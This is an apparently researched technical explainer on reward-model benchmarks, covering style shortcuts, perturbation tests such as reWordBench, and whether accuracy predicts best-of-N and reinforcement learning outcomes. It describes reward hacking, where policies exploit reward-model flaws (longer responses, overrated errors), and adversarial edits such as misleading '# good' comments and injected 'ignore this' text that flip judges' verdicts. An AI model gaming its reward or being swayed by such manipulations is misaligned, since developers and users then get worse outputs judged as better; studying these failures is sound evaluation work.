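Testing on **generators absent from training** shows whether the reward model can recognise quality in an unfamiliar style. In this example, D usually wins, but the reward model prefers D's response in only 56% of the pairs D wins. A developer who used this reward model to judge a new policy could reject a better one.

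### A good record as real evidence

Stronger models write better responses on average, so a reward model with perfect judgement would also favour their responses. Some agreement with the generators' records is therefore a sign of skill, and Zhu and colleagues treat agreement with Arena ratings as the ideal.

Wrong labels are also concentrated in the slice of surprising winners, so a moderate drop in accuracy there does not prove that a reward model relies on a shortcut. Suppose the generator with the better record wrote the better response in 70% of comparisons, and 10% of the labels are wrong. That generator would then be labelled the winner 66% of the time, the same share as in EmoPrefer. A perfect judge would match 90% of all the labels but only 79% of those that contradict the record.

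EmoPrefer's trained judges drop much further than that. The Qwen2.5-Omni judge, which wasn't trained on the labels, scored only 36.5 on the same slice. Its choices may reflect real differences in quality between the generators, or a stylistic preference it shares with the annotators. The audit can't separate these explanations.

A generator's record is of little use in a reward model, even when the record is deserved. It can't help rank several responses from one policy, and a policy can learn to imitate a strong generator's style without matching its accuracy. The record does help when a system chooses between finished responses from several known models, but the system's developer can look it up directly, so the reward model is worth running only for what it adds to the record.

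### Balanced pairing

Benchmark makers can remove the clue of model identity by balancing the wins within each pair of generators, as Yang and colleagues recommend. If A beat B in 140 of 200 comparisons, the makers keep all 60 of B's wins and a random 60 of A's. The identity-only baseline then scores 50% on that pair, while the test still compares responses from different models.

Each model's wins and losses should also balance within each task. Suppose A wins 80 of 100 maths comparisons against B, and B wins 80 of 100 writing comparisons. The overall record is even, but a reward model that can identify both the task and which model wrote each response can score 80%. Curci and colleagues make the same point about stylistic habits, which can cancel out over a whole dataset and still predict the preferred response in every domain.

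Balancing discards 80 of the 200 comparisons between A and B. It also raises the share of wrong labels, because labels with a surprising winner are more often wrong. In the earlier example with 10% label errors, a perfect judge would match about 87% of the balanced labels instead of 90%. Checking the labels with surprising winners by hand would recover much of that loss.

The alternative is to take both responses from one generator, as RewardBench 2 does for precise instructions. Two samples from the same model may be so alike that annotators struggle to choose between them, so this works best when a program can check the answer. RM-Bench avoids this problem in its chat comparisons by having GPT-4o write a good response and then inserting an error, sometimes by changing a single word. People then confirm which version is correct. Both versions come from the same model, but planted errors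 may be easier to detect than those a model makes on its own.

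## Adversarial and perturbed comparisons

Planted errors are harder to catch when the wrong response also looks better than the right one. Liu and colleagues, who built RM-Bench, scored three explanations of Schrödinger's cat with the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B. The correct one, which mentions quantum superposition, got 4.48. A copy that incorrectly replaces superposition with entanglement got 4.47. A third version with the same error and an added clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics got 4.66.

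Adversarial comparisons make the rejected response attractive while keeping it worse than the chosen one. Perturbed comparisons edit an existing comparison in a way that shouldn't change the answer, such as adding spaces around the punctuation. They test whether the reward model still ranks the same response higher after the edit.

### The three-by-three style grid

For each of its 1,327 prompts, RM-Bench has a right and a wrong response in three styles. The original responses are detailed and use Markdown, which adds headings, bold text and lists. GPT-4o removed the formatting to make plain versions, then summarised those to make concise ones. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. Here is an invented grid of a reward model's accuracies:

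| Chosen response | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 72% | 48% | 36% |
| Detailed | 90% | 74% | 57% |
| Detailed with Markdown | 96% | 87% | 73% |

*AdaJudge* (2026), which also uses RM-Bench, defines its three accuracies by which response has the more elaborate style:

- **Easy** covers the three cells below the diagonal, where the chosen response is more elaborate: (90 + 96 + 87) / 3 = 91%.
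- **Normal** covers the diagonal, where the styles match: (72 + 74 + 73) / 3 = 73%.
- **Hard** covers the three cells above the diagonal, where the rejected response is more elaborate: (48 + 36 + 57) / 3 = 47%.

The average is 70.3%, the same as for a model that ignored style and scored 70.3% in every cell. A preference for polish raises accuracy in the easy cells and lowers it in the hard ones, so most of its effect cancels out in the average.

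In the 2024 results, BTRM-Qwen2-7b-0613 and SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had almost the same average accuracy, at 64.9% and 64.8%. But BTRM scored 90.7% on easy comparisons and 34.5% on hard ones, while SOLAR scored 57.5% and 69.4%. BTRM strongly favours polished text, and SOLAR slightly favours plain text.

The hard cells are harder in some subjects than in others. In chat, correct Markdown responses average 423 tokens and correct concise ones 40, compared with 664 and 503 in code. Length differs even on the diagonal, where detailed wrong answers in chat are about 16% longer than detailed right ones.

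### Scores since 2024

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average in the original 2024 results, at 70.1%. Its hard accuracy was 46.6% overall, 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code. These figures are now out of date, but many later papers report only averages, so it is difficult to tell how much hard accuracy has improved.

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) is an exception. It describes PRISM, a reward model trained to ignore several shortcuts, including length and flattery. PRISM scored 90.6% on easy comparisons, 76.3% on normal ones and 46.9% on hard ones, almost the same pattern as Skywork's. (The paper gives an average of 71.0%, but these three figures average 71.3%.) The scores PRISM gave responses on RM-Bench had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery, yet its accuracy on hard comparisons was below chance. The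 training did not target Markdown, which may be part of the reason.

In 2026, Chen and colleagues reported averages for small judges:

| Judge | Chat | Math | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEP-GRM-Qwen3-8B | 71.2% | 73.4% | 64.2% | 93.9% | 75.7% |
| JudgeLRM-Qwen3-8B | 54.2% | 86.4% | 65.5% | 91.3% | 74.4% |
| STEP-GRM-Qwen3-4B | 69.6% | 71.9% | 61.5% | 92.8% | 74.0% |

An average of 75.7% is compatible with any hard accuracy from 27% to 100%, because the easy and normal accuracies can't exceed 100%. These small judges also don't represent the best reward models of 2026.

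### Twenty-eight edits that should not matter

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 kinds of edit to RewardBench comparisons. Some wrap the text in a fixed template, some imitate everyday noise such as typos, and others target code, maths or safety. The same change usually applies to both responses, so even if it makes them worse, their order should stay the same. These are accuracies before and after eight of the edits:

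| Edit | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | InternLM2-20B-Reward | Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side of every text | 91% → 92% | 92% → 91% | 95% → 95% |
| One letter missing from 30% of words | 91% → 88% | 88% → 82% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 92% → 82% |
| Look-alike characters from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% | 92% → 59% |
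| Chosen response pasted above the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 91% → 82% | 92% → 83% | 95% → 81% |
| Answer formats swapped in maths | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 97% → 83% |
| "# bad" after every line of both programs | 93% → 93% | 96% → 94% | 99% → 99% |
| "# bad" in the chosen program, "# good" in the rejected one | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 99% → 42% |

The last edit is openly adversarial, but the comments don't change what the programs do. The format swap reverses the boxed-answer clue in RewardBench's maths comparisons. Without the box, Skywork's accuracy fell by 22 points while InternLM2's didn't fall, so the same artefact can inflate one model's score without affecting another's.

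The edits also changed the rankings of the seven reward models that output scores. The model that was most accurate on the original comparisons lost its lead after 18 of the 28 edits.

### Training for consistency

Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores. For a response *y* with human rating *t* and paraphrase *ỹ*, the loss is

$$\left(s(x,y)-t\right)^2+\alpha\left(s(x,y)-s(x,\tilde y)\right)^2$$

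The first term fits the rating, and the second penalises any difference between the two scores. A larger *α* puts more weight on consistency, and the team set it to 10.

| Part of RewardBench | Standard training | Drop | Consistency training | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 15.3 | 90.5% → 82.6% | 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 16.6 | 66.4% → 57.7% | 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 9.2 | 78.9% → 73.1% | 5.8 |
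| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 20.7 | 84.9% → 69.1% | 15.8 |

The drops in accuracy shrank everywhere, and most of the improvement came on edits other than paraphrasing, none of which the model had seen in training. But a smaller drop can come from a lower starting point. On Chat Hard, the consistent model was 4.2 points less accurate before the edits and only 3.6 points more accurate after them. On Safety, it was less accurate both before and after, probably because the training data had no dedicated safety examples. A model that gave every response the same score would have no drop, so testers should report accuracy after the edits as well as the drop.

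### Level accuracy with many flips

The flip rate is the share of comparisons on which the verdict changes after an edit. All-variants accuracy is the share on which the model is right about the original and every edited version. In this invented test of 100 comparisons, the edit leaves accuracy unchanged:

| | Right after the edit | Wrong after the edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 65 | 15 | 80 |
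| Wrong before | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy is 80% on both versions of the comparisons, but 30% of the verdicts flip between versions, 15% from right to wrong and 15% from wrong to right, so only 65% of comparisons are judged correctly in both. The change in accuracy is the difference between these two groups of flips, while the flip rate is their sum.

Wu and colleagues report accuracies instead of flips, but these limit what the flip rate could be. When Skywork's accuracy moved from 91% to 92% after the quotation marks, between about 1% and 17% of its verdicts could have changed. Adding "# bad" to every line of both programs raised the accuracy of another model, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, from 70% to 91%, so the meaningless comment changed at least a fifth of its verdicts.

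All-variants accuracy depends heavily on the number of variants and on how much the model's errors overlap between them. If a model scores 80% on each of five versions of a test set, its all-variants accuracy is 80% if it fails on the same comparisons every time, 33% if its errors are independent, and 0% if it fails on a different fifth of the comparisons in each version. On RM-Bench, a model gets all nine comparisons for a prompt right only if its lowest score for a right response is higher than its highest score for a wrong one. A model with the invented grid above could do this on at most 36% of prompts, because that is its accuracy in its worst cell. Random scores would do it on 5% of prompts.

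A low flip rate doesn't show that a model is accurate, since the model can be consistently wrong. A judge that samples its answers may also change its verdict on identical text, so testers should run the original comparisons twice and report the flip rate between the two runs as a baseline.

### Testing for a fall in confidence

After an edit, a reward model may also still prefer the same response, but only by a narrow margin. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures the change in the model's confidence in the chosen response, which is the Bradley-Terry probability σ(*m*) for a margin *m*. Five of its ten edits add quotation marks, spaces around punctuation, a random username, a random web link or typos to the prompt. The other five change the responses through synonyms, extra length, Markdown, translation, or a combination of the last three.

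Here is how the test works on five invented comparisons:

| Comparison | Confidence before | Confidence after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

Every confidence stays above 0.5, so no verdict changes and accuracy is 100% throughout. Confidence falls by 0.08 on average. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the falls, 0.091, gives an effect size of 0.88.

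If the edit had no systematic effect, each fall would be equally likely to have a plus or a minus sign. Five falls have 32 possible combinations of signs, and three of these give an average at least as high as the observed average. The p-value is 3/32, or 9.4%, so this small test doesn't establish a fall. With more comparisons, the program uses a large random sample of sign combinations instead of all of them.

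Zang and colleagues ran this test on 26 reward models with RM-Bench's chat comparisons. To correct for multiple testing, they used a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which is less strict than Holm correction and limits the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. Translation significantly lowered the confidence of 22 models and synonyms that of 20, but extra quotation marks did so for only two. Four models showed no significant drop in confidence under any edit.

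A model can pass this test and still be affected, because the test detects only drops in confidence. When both responses gained Markdown, the confidence of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B rose by about half a standard deviation. A model that can't tell right from wrong would also pass, because its confidence is already at chance level. The results also depend on the scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by 100 pushes most confidences close to 0 or 1, so the test then mainly detects reversed preferences.

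### A search for surface cues in RewardBench 2

Testers can only edit the cues they think of. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for cues. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short function that returns true or false for any text. A second model checks that the code matches its description. The program then uses an odds ratio and Fisher's exact test to check whether each pattern is more common with one label, and keeps only patterns that pass again on a separate part of the data.

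For example, if 60 of 100 chosen responses and 40 of 100 rejected responses contain a pattern, the odds are 60/40 and 40/60, and the odds ratio is 2.25. A ratio of 1 means the pattern gives no information about the label.

In August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava reported that this search found interpretable cues in RewardBench 2. This shows a correlation in the data, but not that any reward model uses the cues. On other tasks, they also had a language model edit out each cue while keeping the meaning, then checked whether the classifier's prediction changed. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the classifier BERT relied on nine of ten cues and the similar RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on any cues for sentiment. They did not run this step on RewardBench 2, but a tester could remove each cue from both responses and count how often a reward model's preference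 flips.

### Edits that change the answer by accident

All these tests assume that the right answer stays the same, but some edits break that assumption. In one reWordBench example, the prompt asks for two ocean animals, and converting the chosen response to speech and back changed "Dolphin and shark" to "Dolphin in Shark." Deleting one random word can remove a "not". Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't strictly guarantee that the paraphrases keep their meaning, although small manual checks looked reasonable. They also encoded prompts by shifting each letter two places, but the printed instructions describe a shift of 13, so some of the drop in accuracy on that edit may come from misleading instructions.

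RM-Bench has a similar risk. Its chat summaries shorten wrong answers from about 400 tokens to 40, which could remove the error. Liu and colleagues describe checking correctness when they collected the responses, before GPT-4o rewrote them.

Zang and colleagues describe their response edits as semantically equivalent, but later write that synonyms and translation "alter the semantic core of the response". Lower confidence after translation can also be sensible, because if a question is in English and both responses are in another language, neither is much use and the difference between them may matter less.

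Testers can estimate how often the edits change the right answer by having people judge a random sample of edited comparisons without seeing the originals or their labels. If the right answer has changed in 10% of them, a perfect reward model would have a flip rate of about 10%, and testers should compare other models' flip rates with that figure.

### Filtering against one model

Adversarial filtering makes a test harder by running a model on a large pool of comparisons and keeping those it gets wrong. This is unfair to the model used for filtering. Suppose models A and B are both 80% accurate on a pool of 1,000, and the tester keeps the 200 that A got wrong. A scores 0% on these. B scores 80% if its errors are unrelated to A's, or 50% if half of its 200 errors are on comparisons A also got wrong. Models built on the same base as A will probably share more of its errors and so rank lower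 than they should.

Filtering also concentrates label errors. Suppose A is truly right on 90% of a pool in which 5% of the labels are wrong, and the two kinds of error are independent. A will disagree with the label on 14% of comparisons, and nearly a third of those will have a wrong label. A perfect reward model would therefore score only 68% on the filtered test.

RM-Bench applied a milder filter. For code, Liu and colleagues sampled several GPT-4o solutions to each of 984 problems and kept the 228 problems with both a right and a wrong solution. This selects problems that GPT-4o solves unreliably, so it might also judge them poorly. Even so, GPT-4o scored 63.6% on code in Chen's results, higher than any of the older judges and scorers in the comparison.

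Wu and colleagues avoided the problem by designing their edits without reference to any particular model, and they expect edits tuned to a model to cause larger drops. Testers who do filter should use several models from different families, recheck the remaining labels, and leave the filtering models out of the ranking. They should also publish accuracy on a random sample of the unfiltered pool, because the error rate on a filtered test doesn't measure how often a model fails on ordinary comparisons.

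## Whether accuracy predicts the results of using the reward model

Developers care about a reward model's error rate because of what it implies about the quality of the responses picked in best-of-N sampling or of the policy after reinforcement learning. Testing every reward model in the real task would measure that quality directly, but training runs are expensive, so developers use accuracy to decide which reward models to try.

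### Rare errors under strong selection

Both uses favour high-scoring responses, including those the reward model overrates. Suppose 1% of a policy's responses have a flaw, such as an invented citation, that makes the reward model score them above all others. A random pair contains exactly one flawed response about 2% of the time, so the flaw lowers pairwise accuracy by at most 2 points. But the reward model picks a flawed response for 15% of prompts with best-of-16, 47% with best-of-64 and 92% with best-of-256.

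Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because the flaw becomes more common as training goes on, and the policy may start writing responses unlike any in the test set. In overoptimisation, a form of reward hacking, the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its scores by writing longer responses, while response lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. Higher RewardBench scores did not necessarily lead to better results on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark.

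Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, worked out what accuracy would imply in the simplest case, where a score is the response's true quality plus independent noise and both follow a normal distribution. If quality has variance *σ_r*² and noise has variance *σ*², the share of any rise in score that reflects real quality is

$$d=\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac12+\frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{d}$$

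| Pairwise accuracy | Share of the rise in score that is real (*d*) | Best-of-N gain, compared with perfect selection (√*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 31% |
| 70% | 35% | 59% |
| 80% | 65% | 81% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

Under these assumptions, true quality never falls as N grows, and reward models with equal accuracy give equal results. Wen and colleagues' experiments contradicted both predictions. As selection became stronger, true quality showed almost no decline with some reward models but declined clearly with others of similar accuracy, so their errors must have included more than random noise.

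### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Those experiments were an early controlled study of how accuracy relates to results. Nobody can write down people's true preferences as a formula, so Wen and colleagues used a reward model in their place. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 8B model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each of the ten took a turn as the "true" reward while the other nine served as imperfect proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each one, the team measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench comparisons, then optimised a policy for the proxy and calculated how much of the possible gain it achieved:

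$$\frac{\text{true score after optimising for the proxy}-\text{starting true score}}{\text{true score after optimising for the true reward}-\text{starting true score}}$$

If the policy's score starts at 1.0 and rises to 3.0 with the true reward but to 2.0 with the proxy, the proxy gives half the possible gain.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this result, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Best-of-N is probably easier to predict because it only picks among responses that the starting policy already writes. PPO changes the policy, and Wen and colleagues ran it without the usual penalty for drifting from the original model.

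This setup makes it easier for accuracy to predict the results of using a reward model, because the ten reward models share a base model and differ mainly in label noise, while public reward models also differ in their training data and biases.

### Which comparisons predict results best

Wen and colleagues also calculated how well accuracy on each category of RewardBench predicts results on each category:

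| Results on | Best-of-N: accuracy on the same category | Best-of-N: best other category | PPO: accuracy on the same category | PPO: best other category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.53 | 0.68 (Chat Hard) | 0.35 | 0.61 (Safety) |
| Chat Hard | 0.68 | 0.66 (Safety) | 0.48 | 0.58 (Safety) |
| Code | 0.72 | 0.65 (Safety) | 0.53 | 0.46 (Safety) |
| Math | 0.61 | 0.34 (Chat Hard) | 0.15 | 0.31 (Safety) |
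| Safety | 0.69 | 0.71 (Chat Hard) | 0.53 | 0.52 (Chat Hard) |

For best-of-N, measuring accuracy only on test prompts of the same kind as the task clearly improves the prediction of results for maths, and somewhat improves it for code. For PPO, accuracy on maths barely predicts results on maths. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt influence each other during PPO because one set of weights handles all of them.

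How well accuracy predicts results also depends on the quality of the compared responses. The team ranked several responses per prompt by true reward and built tests from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy predicted best-of-N results most closely when the chosen response came from the middle of the ranking and the rejected one from lower down. For PPO, the most predictive tests took the chosen response from near the top and the rejected one from the middle. This makes sense because PPO pushes the policy towards excellent responses, which the reward model then has to distinguish from fairly good ones.

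Testing on five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. These gains are smaller than the variation between the test sets with two responses. With the total number of responses fixed, more responses per prompt generally worked better than more prompts. But ranking five responses takes more human comparisons than ranking two, and with the number of comparisons fixed, the advantage faded quickly for best-of-N and was insignificant for PPO.

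### RewardBench 2 and Preference Proxy Evaluations

Malik and colleagues tested best-of-N on a much larger scale. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the response it scored highest. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the test results of the responses they selected. Scores in the Factuality domain predicted these results best, and Math scores were especially predictive of results in maths and coding.

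Reinforcement learning gave different results. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy by PPO with 17 reward models. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The weakest reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced policies of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 that DPO reached with the same preference data. This levelling off may come partly from reporting the best checkpoint for each reward model, which hides any later decline.

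Results dropped well below that level when the reward model and the policy came from different lineages. Reward models built on Llama Instruct often failed to improve the Tulu policy, even when they had top benchmark scores. Results dropped less when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Reward models slightly favour their own base model's responses, but nobody has shown that this causes the drop. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy a leading reward model's training recipe in their own setup instead of using the finished model.

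Frick and colleagues measured results with human votes, which is unusual. For their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Nine reward models scored these responses, and they used each model's scores to build a separate dataset for DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes comparing the nine trained policies and a few untrained models, without knowing which was which.

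The untrained Llama model had an Arena score of 1178. The best of the nine policies reached 1216, but four scored slightly below the untrained model, including the one trained with the largest reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. Accuracy on the benchmark's human preference comparisons best predicted the policies' Arena scores, with a correlation of 0.77. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores.

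The correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues used each model's accuracy on its weakest categories instead of its average accuracy. They suggest that a policy can exploit any weak category during training. This supports reporting accuracy on the weakest categories, but a rise of 0.03 means little with nine reward models, because the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The benchmark's comparisons also came from the same website as the votes, which probably made the votes easier to predict.

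### Weaker correlations in 2026

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, the largest of the newer reinforcement learning studies, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four policies with each of 13 reward models, using a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. Ma and colleagues compared their personalised benchmark with best-of-N and PPO results. *PRMB* (2026) tests reward models on counselling conversations and checks how closely the selected responses resemble those of real counsellors. *R-Align* (2026) studies judges that explain their verdicts.

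| Study | Reward models | Use | Correlation of accuracy with results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10, with flipped labels | best-of-N | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10, with flipped labels | PPO | 0.61 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | best-of-16 | 0.87 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 0.77 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | reinforcement learning, four policies | below 0.4, sometimes negative |
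| Ma and colleagues | apparently 6 | best-of-N | 0.26 |
| Ma and colleagues | apparently 6 | PPO | 0.37 |
| *PRMB* | apparently 9 | best-of-N | 0.70 |
| *R-Align* | judges scoring 73% to 76% | RLHF | 0.37 |

The table mixes two kinds of correlation. The counts marked "apparently" are those that fit the published figures. With six reward models, a correlation of 0.37 could occur by chance even if there were no relation.

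A correlation also depends on how much the reward models differ. Malik and colleagues included many weak models as well as strong ones, so accuracy varied widely. The *R-Align* judges had accuracies within about 3 points of each other on HelpSteer3, and the standard error on a test of 1,000 comparisons would be 1.4 points. The results of using these judges were still predictable, because a stricter score that also checks the judge's explanation had a correlation of 0.95 with those results. Developers usually choose among reward models that are all fairly good, so the weaker correlations are more relevant to them.

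### Accurate scores that barely differ

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, found that even a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy slowly if it gives all the policy's responses to a prompt nearly the same score. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely if its score is above the policy's average for that prompt, and the size of the change depends on the gap, so nearly equal scores produce only tiny changes.

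Here is an invented example in which a policy writes four responses with equal probability:

| | True quality | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| Response 2 | 2 | 0.51 | 0.4 |
| Response 3 | 3 | 0.52 | 0.8 |
| Response 4 | 4 | 0.53 | 0.6 |
| **Pairwise accuracy** | | 100% | 83% |
| **Variance of the scores** | | 0.000125 | 0.05 |
| **Best-of-4 picks** | | response 4 | response 3 |
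| **Initial speed of improvement** | | 0.05 | 0.80 |

The last row is the sum, over the four responses, of the score's difference from the average score times the quality's difference from the average quality. In the simplest kind of policy, where each response has its own adjustable weight, true quality initially rises at a rate proportional to this sum. Model B therefore improves the policy 16 times as fast as model A at first, even though it ranks the best two responses in the wrong order. Model A is better for best-of-4, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N.

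Multiplying model A's scores by 20 would give both models the same variance, and A would then be faster (1.0 against 0.8). Razin and colleagues therefore put all scores on a common scale before comparing models. Even on a common scale, a reward model can have low variance on the policy's outputs if it mostly separates responses that the policy rarely writes. Some training algorithms rescale the scores for each prompt, which would also remove A's disadvantage but can magnify noise when the scores are nearly constant.

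To test the theory, the team trained reward models on different mixtures of two kinds of pairs: responses from the policy itself and responses by other models from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They also took the true reward and squeezed its scores together without changing their order. These are four of the resulting reward models:

| Reward model | Variance on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
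|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the rise in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs, and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

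The negative figure for accuracy on the policy's outputs is largely due to the squeezed model, which the team built to be accurate and slow. The five trained reward models rank in the same order on variance as on accuracy on the policy's outputs, so we can't tell from their results which matters more. The experiment does confirm that, early in training, low variance can cancel the benefit of perfect accuracy.

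High variance doesn't guarantee good results either. Razin and colleagues also trained several policies with four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own scores the most, but it was inaccurate, so true reward didn't rise as much. The best reward model also changed from one policy to another, which a single leaderboard can't show.

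### Testing on the policy's own prompts and outputs

Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on other models' responses but low accuracy on the policy's own worked poorly for training and tended to cause overoptimisation. Wen and colleagues found less benefit from sampling the test responses from the policy being optimised. Doing so raised the correlation between accuracy and results from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO, but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N.

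The difference probably comes from how the two teams made their reward models. Flipping labels at random makes a reward model worse on all kinds of responses, so almost any test will detect the decline. A reward model's training source can make it better on some responses than on others, so the result depends on which responses are tested. Public reward models are trained on data from different sources, so testing them on the policy's outputs is safer.

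The tester takes held-out prompts from the same source as the training prompts and has the starting policy write several responses to each. People or a program then label the responses. If the developer plans to use reinforcement learning, the test data should include comparisons between very good and fairly good responses. Because training changes the policy, the tester should repeat the test with responses from later checkpoints.

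The same labelled responses can reveal overoptimisation before any training. Frick and colleagues plotted the true quality of the response each reward model scored highest as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32. On a set of programming problems, that quality fell beyond some point for many reward models. Pairwise accuracy on those problems would be a single number, so it would not show the decline.

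When the correct answers are known, the reward model can be tested throughout training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked its reward on all 25,600 responses from a training run. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, with no sign of overoptimisation. However, in 57% of the groups of eight responses to the same prompt, the responses were all right or all wrong, which gave the policy almost no usable signal. Prompts of more suitable difficulty would have helped, but a more accurate reward model would not, because equally correct answers deserve equal rewards.

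Matching test slices to the intended use is sensible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Accuracy on *PRMB*'s counselling comparisons correlated at 0.70 with results in counselling, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2 scores. With about nine reward models, that difference could easily be due to chance. Wen and colleagues' maths results for best-of-N are better evidence.

Reports of accuracy on the policy's outputs should also include the typical spread of scores among responses to the same prompt, with all reward models on a common scale, and the share of prompts where the spread is close to zero. They should also give the average margin separately for correctly ranked pairs and for errors, to show whether the reward model's margins are larger when it ranks a pair incorrectly.

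### Is accuracy necessary, or sufficient?

Malik and colleagues conclude that a good accuracy score is necessary but not sufficient for strong reinforcement learning. The evidence that it isn't sufficient is strong. Top-scoring reward models failed with a policy from another lineage, and a policy trained slowly with a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores were too close together.

It is less clear whether accuracy is necessary, though in principle it isn't. A reward model could give one excellent response a very high score and rank all the others in reverse order with scores near zero. With 100 possible responses, it would rank only 2% of pairs correctly, but training with it could still lead the policy to produce the excellent one. Razin and colleagues use a similar construction in their proof.

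Shang and colleagues show that some reward model errors help training. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and the rest have −1. If the policy produces the mediocre response much more often than the best one, training on the true rewards first concentrates on the mediocre response and can stall there for a long time. Wrongly scoring the mediocre response at −1 avoids this delay, and the policy moves straight to the best response.

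They used this theory to define harm-aware accuracy, which does not penalize a wrong ranking if the rejected response scores below the policy's average for the prompt. For example, if the policy averages 2.0 and the reward model gives the chosen response 1.0 and the rejected one 1.5, the ranking is wrong, but training will generally make neither response more likely. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted results better than ordinary accuracy, though its correlations also stayed below 0.4. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) test whether a reward model's internal state encodes six qualities, such as correctness and verbosity, instead of testing how it ranks pairs. They report a strong correlation with PPO results, but other teams need to confirm it.

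Low accuracy is still a bad sign despite these exceptions. They depend on errors falling in particular places, and a developer has no reason to expect that from an inaccurate reward model. In Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, the reward models with the lowest scores gave worse policies. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared two judges that check science answers against lists of criteria. The 1.7-billion-parameter judge matched the reference labels better than the 8-billion-parameter one (0.835 against 0.609 on a measure that gives both labels equal weight), and it also trained the better policy. It also gave finer-grained scores, which may have helped. Accuracy is therefore useful for discarding weak candidates before reinforcement learning, but a lead of a few points among the rest is a poor reason to choose one.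 A better way to decide is to do short training runs with two or three finalists and have the resulting policies judged by people or by checks that the reward model didn't influence.

Developers hardly need to predict best-of-N results, because they can measure them directly at the value of N that the system will use. The policy generates candidate responses only once, someone labels them, and every reward model picks from the same set. The result for each reward model is the quality of its picks.
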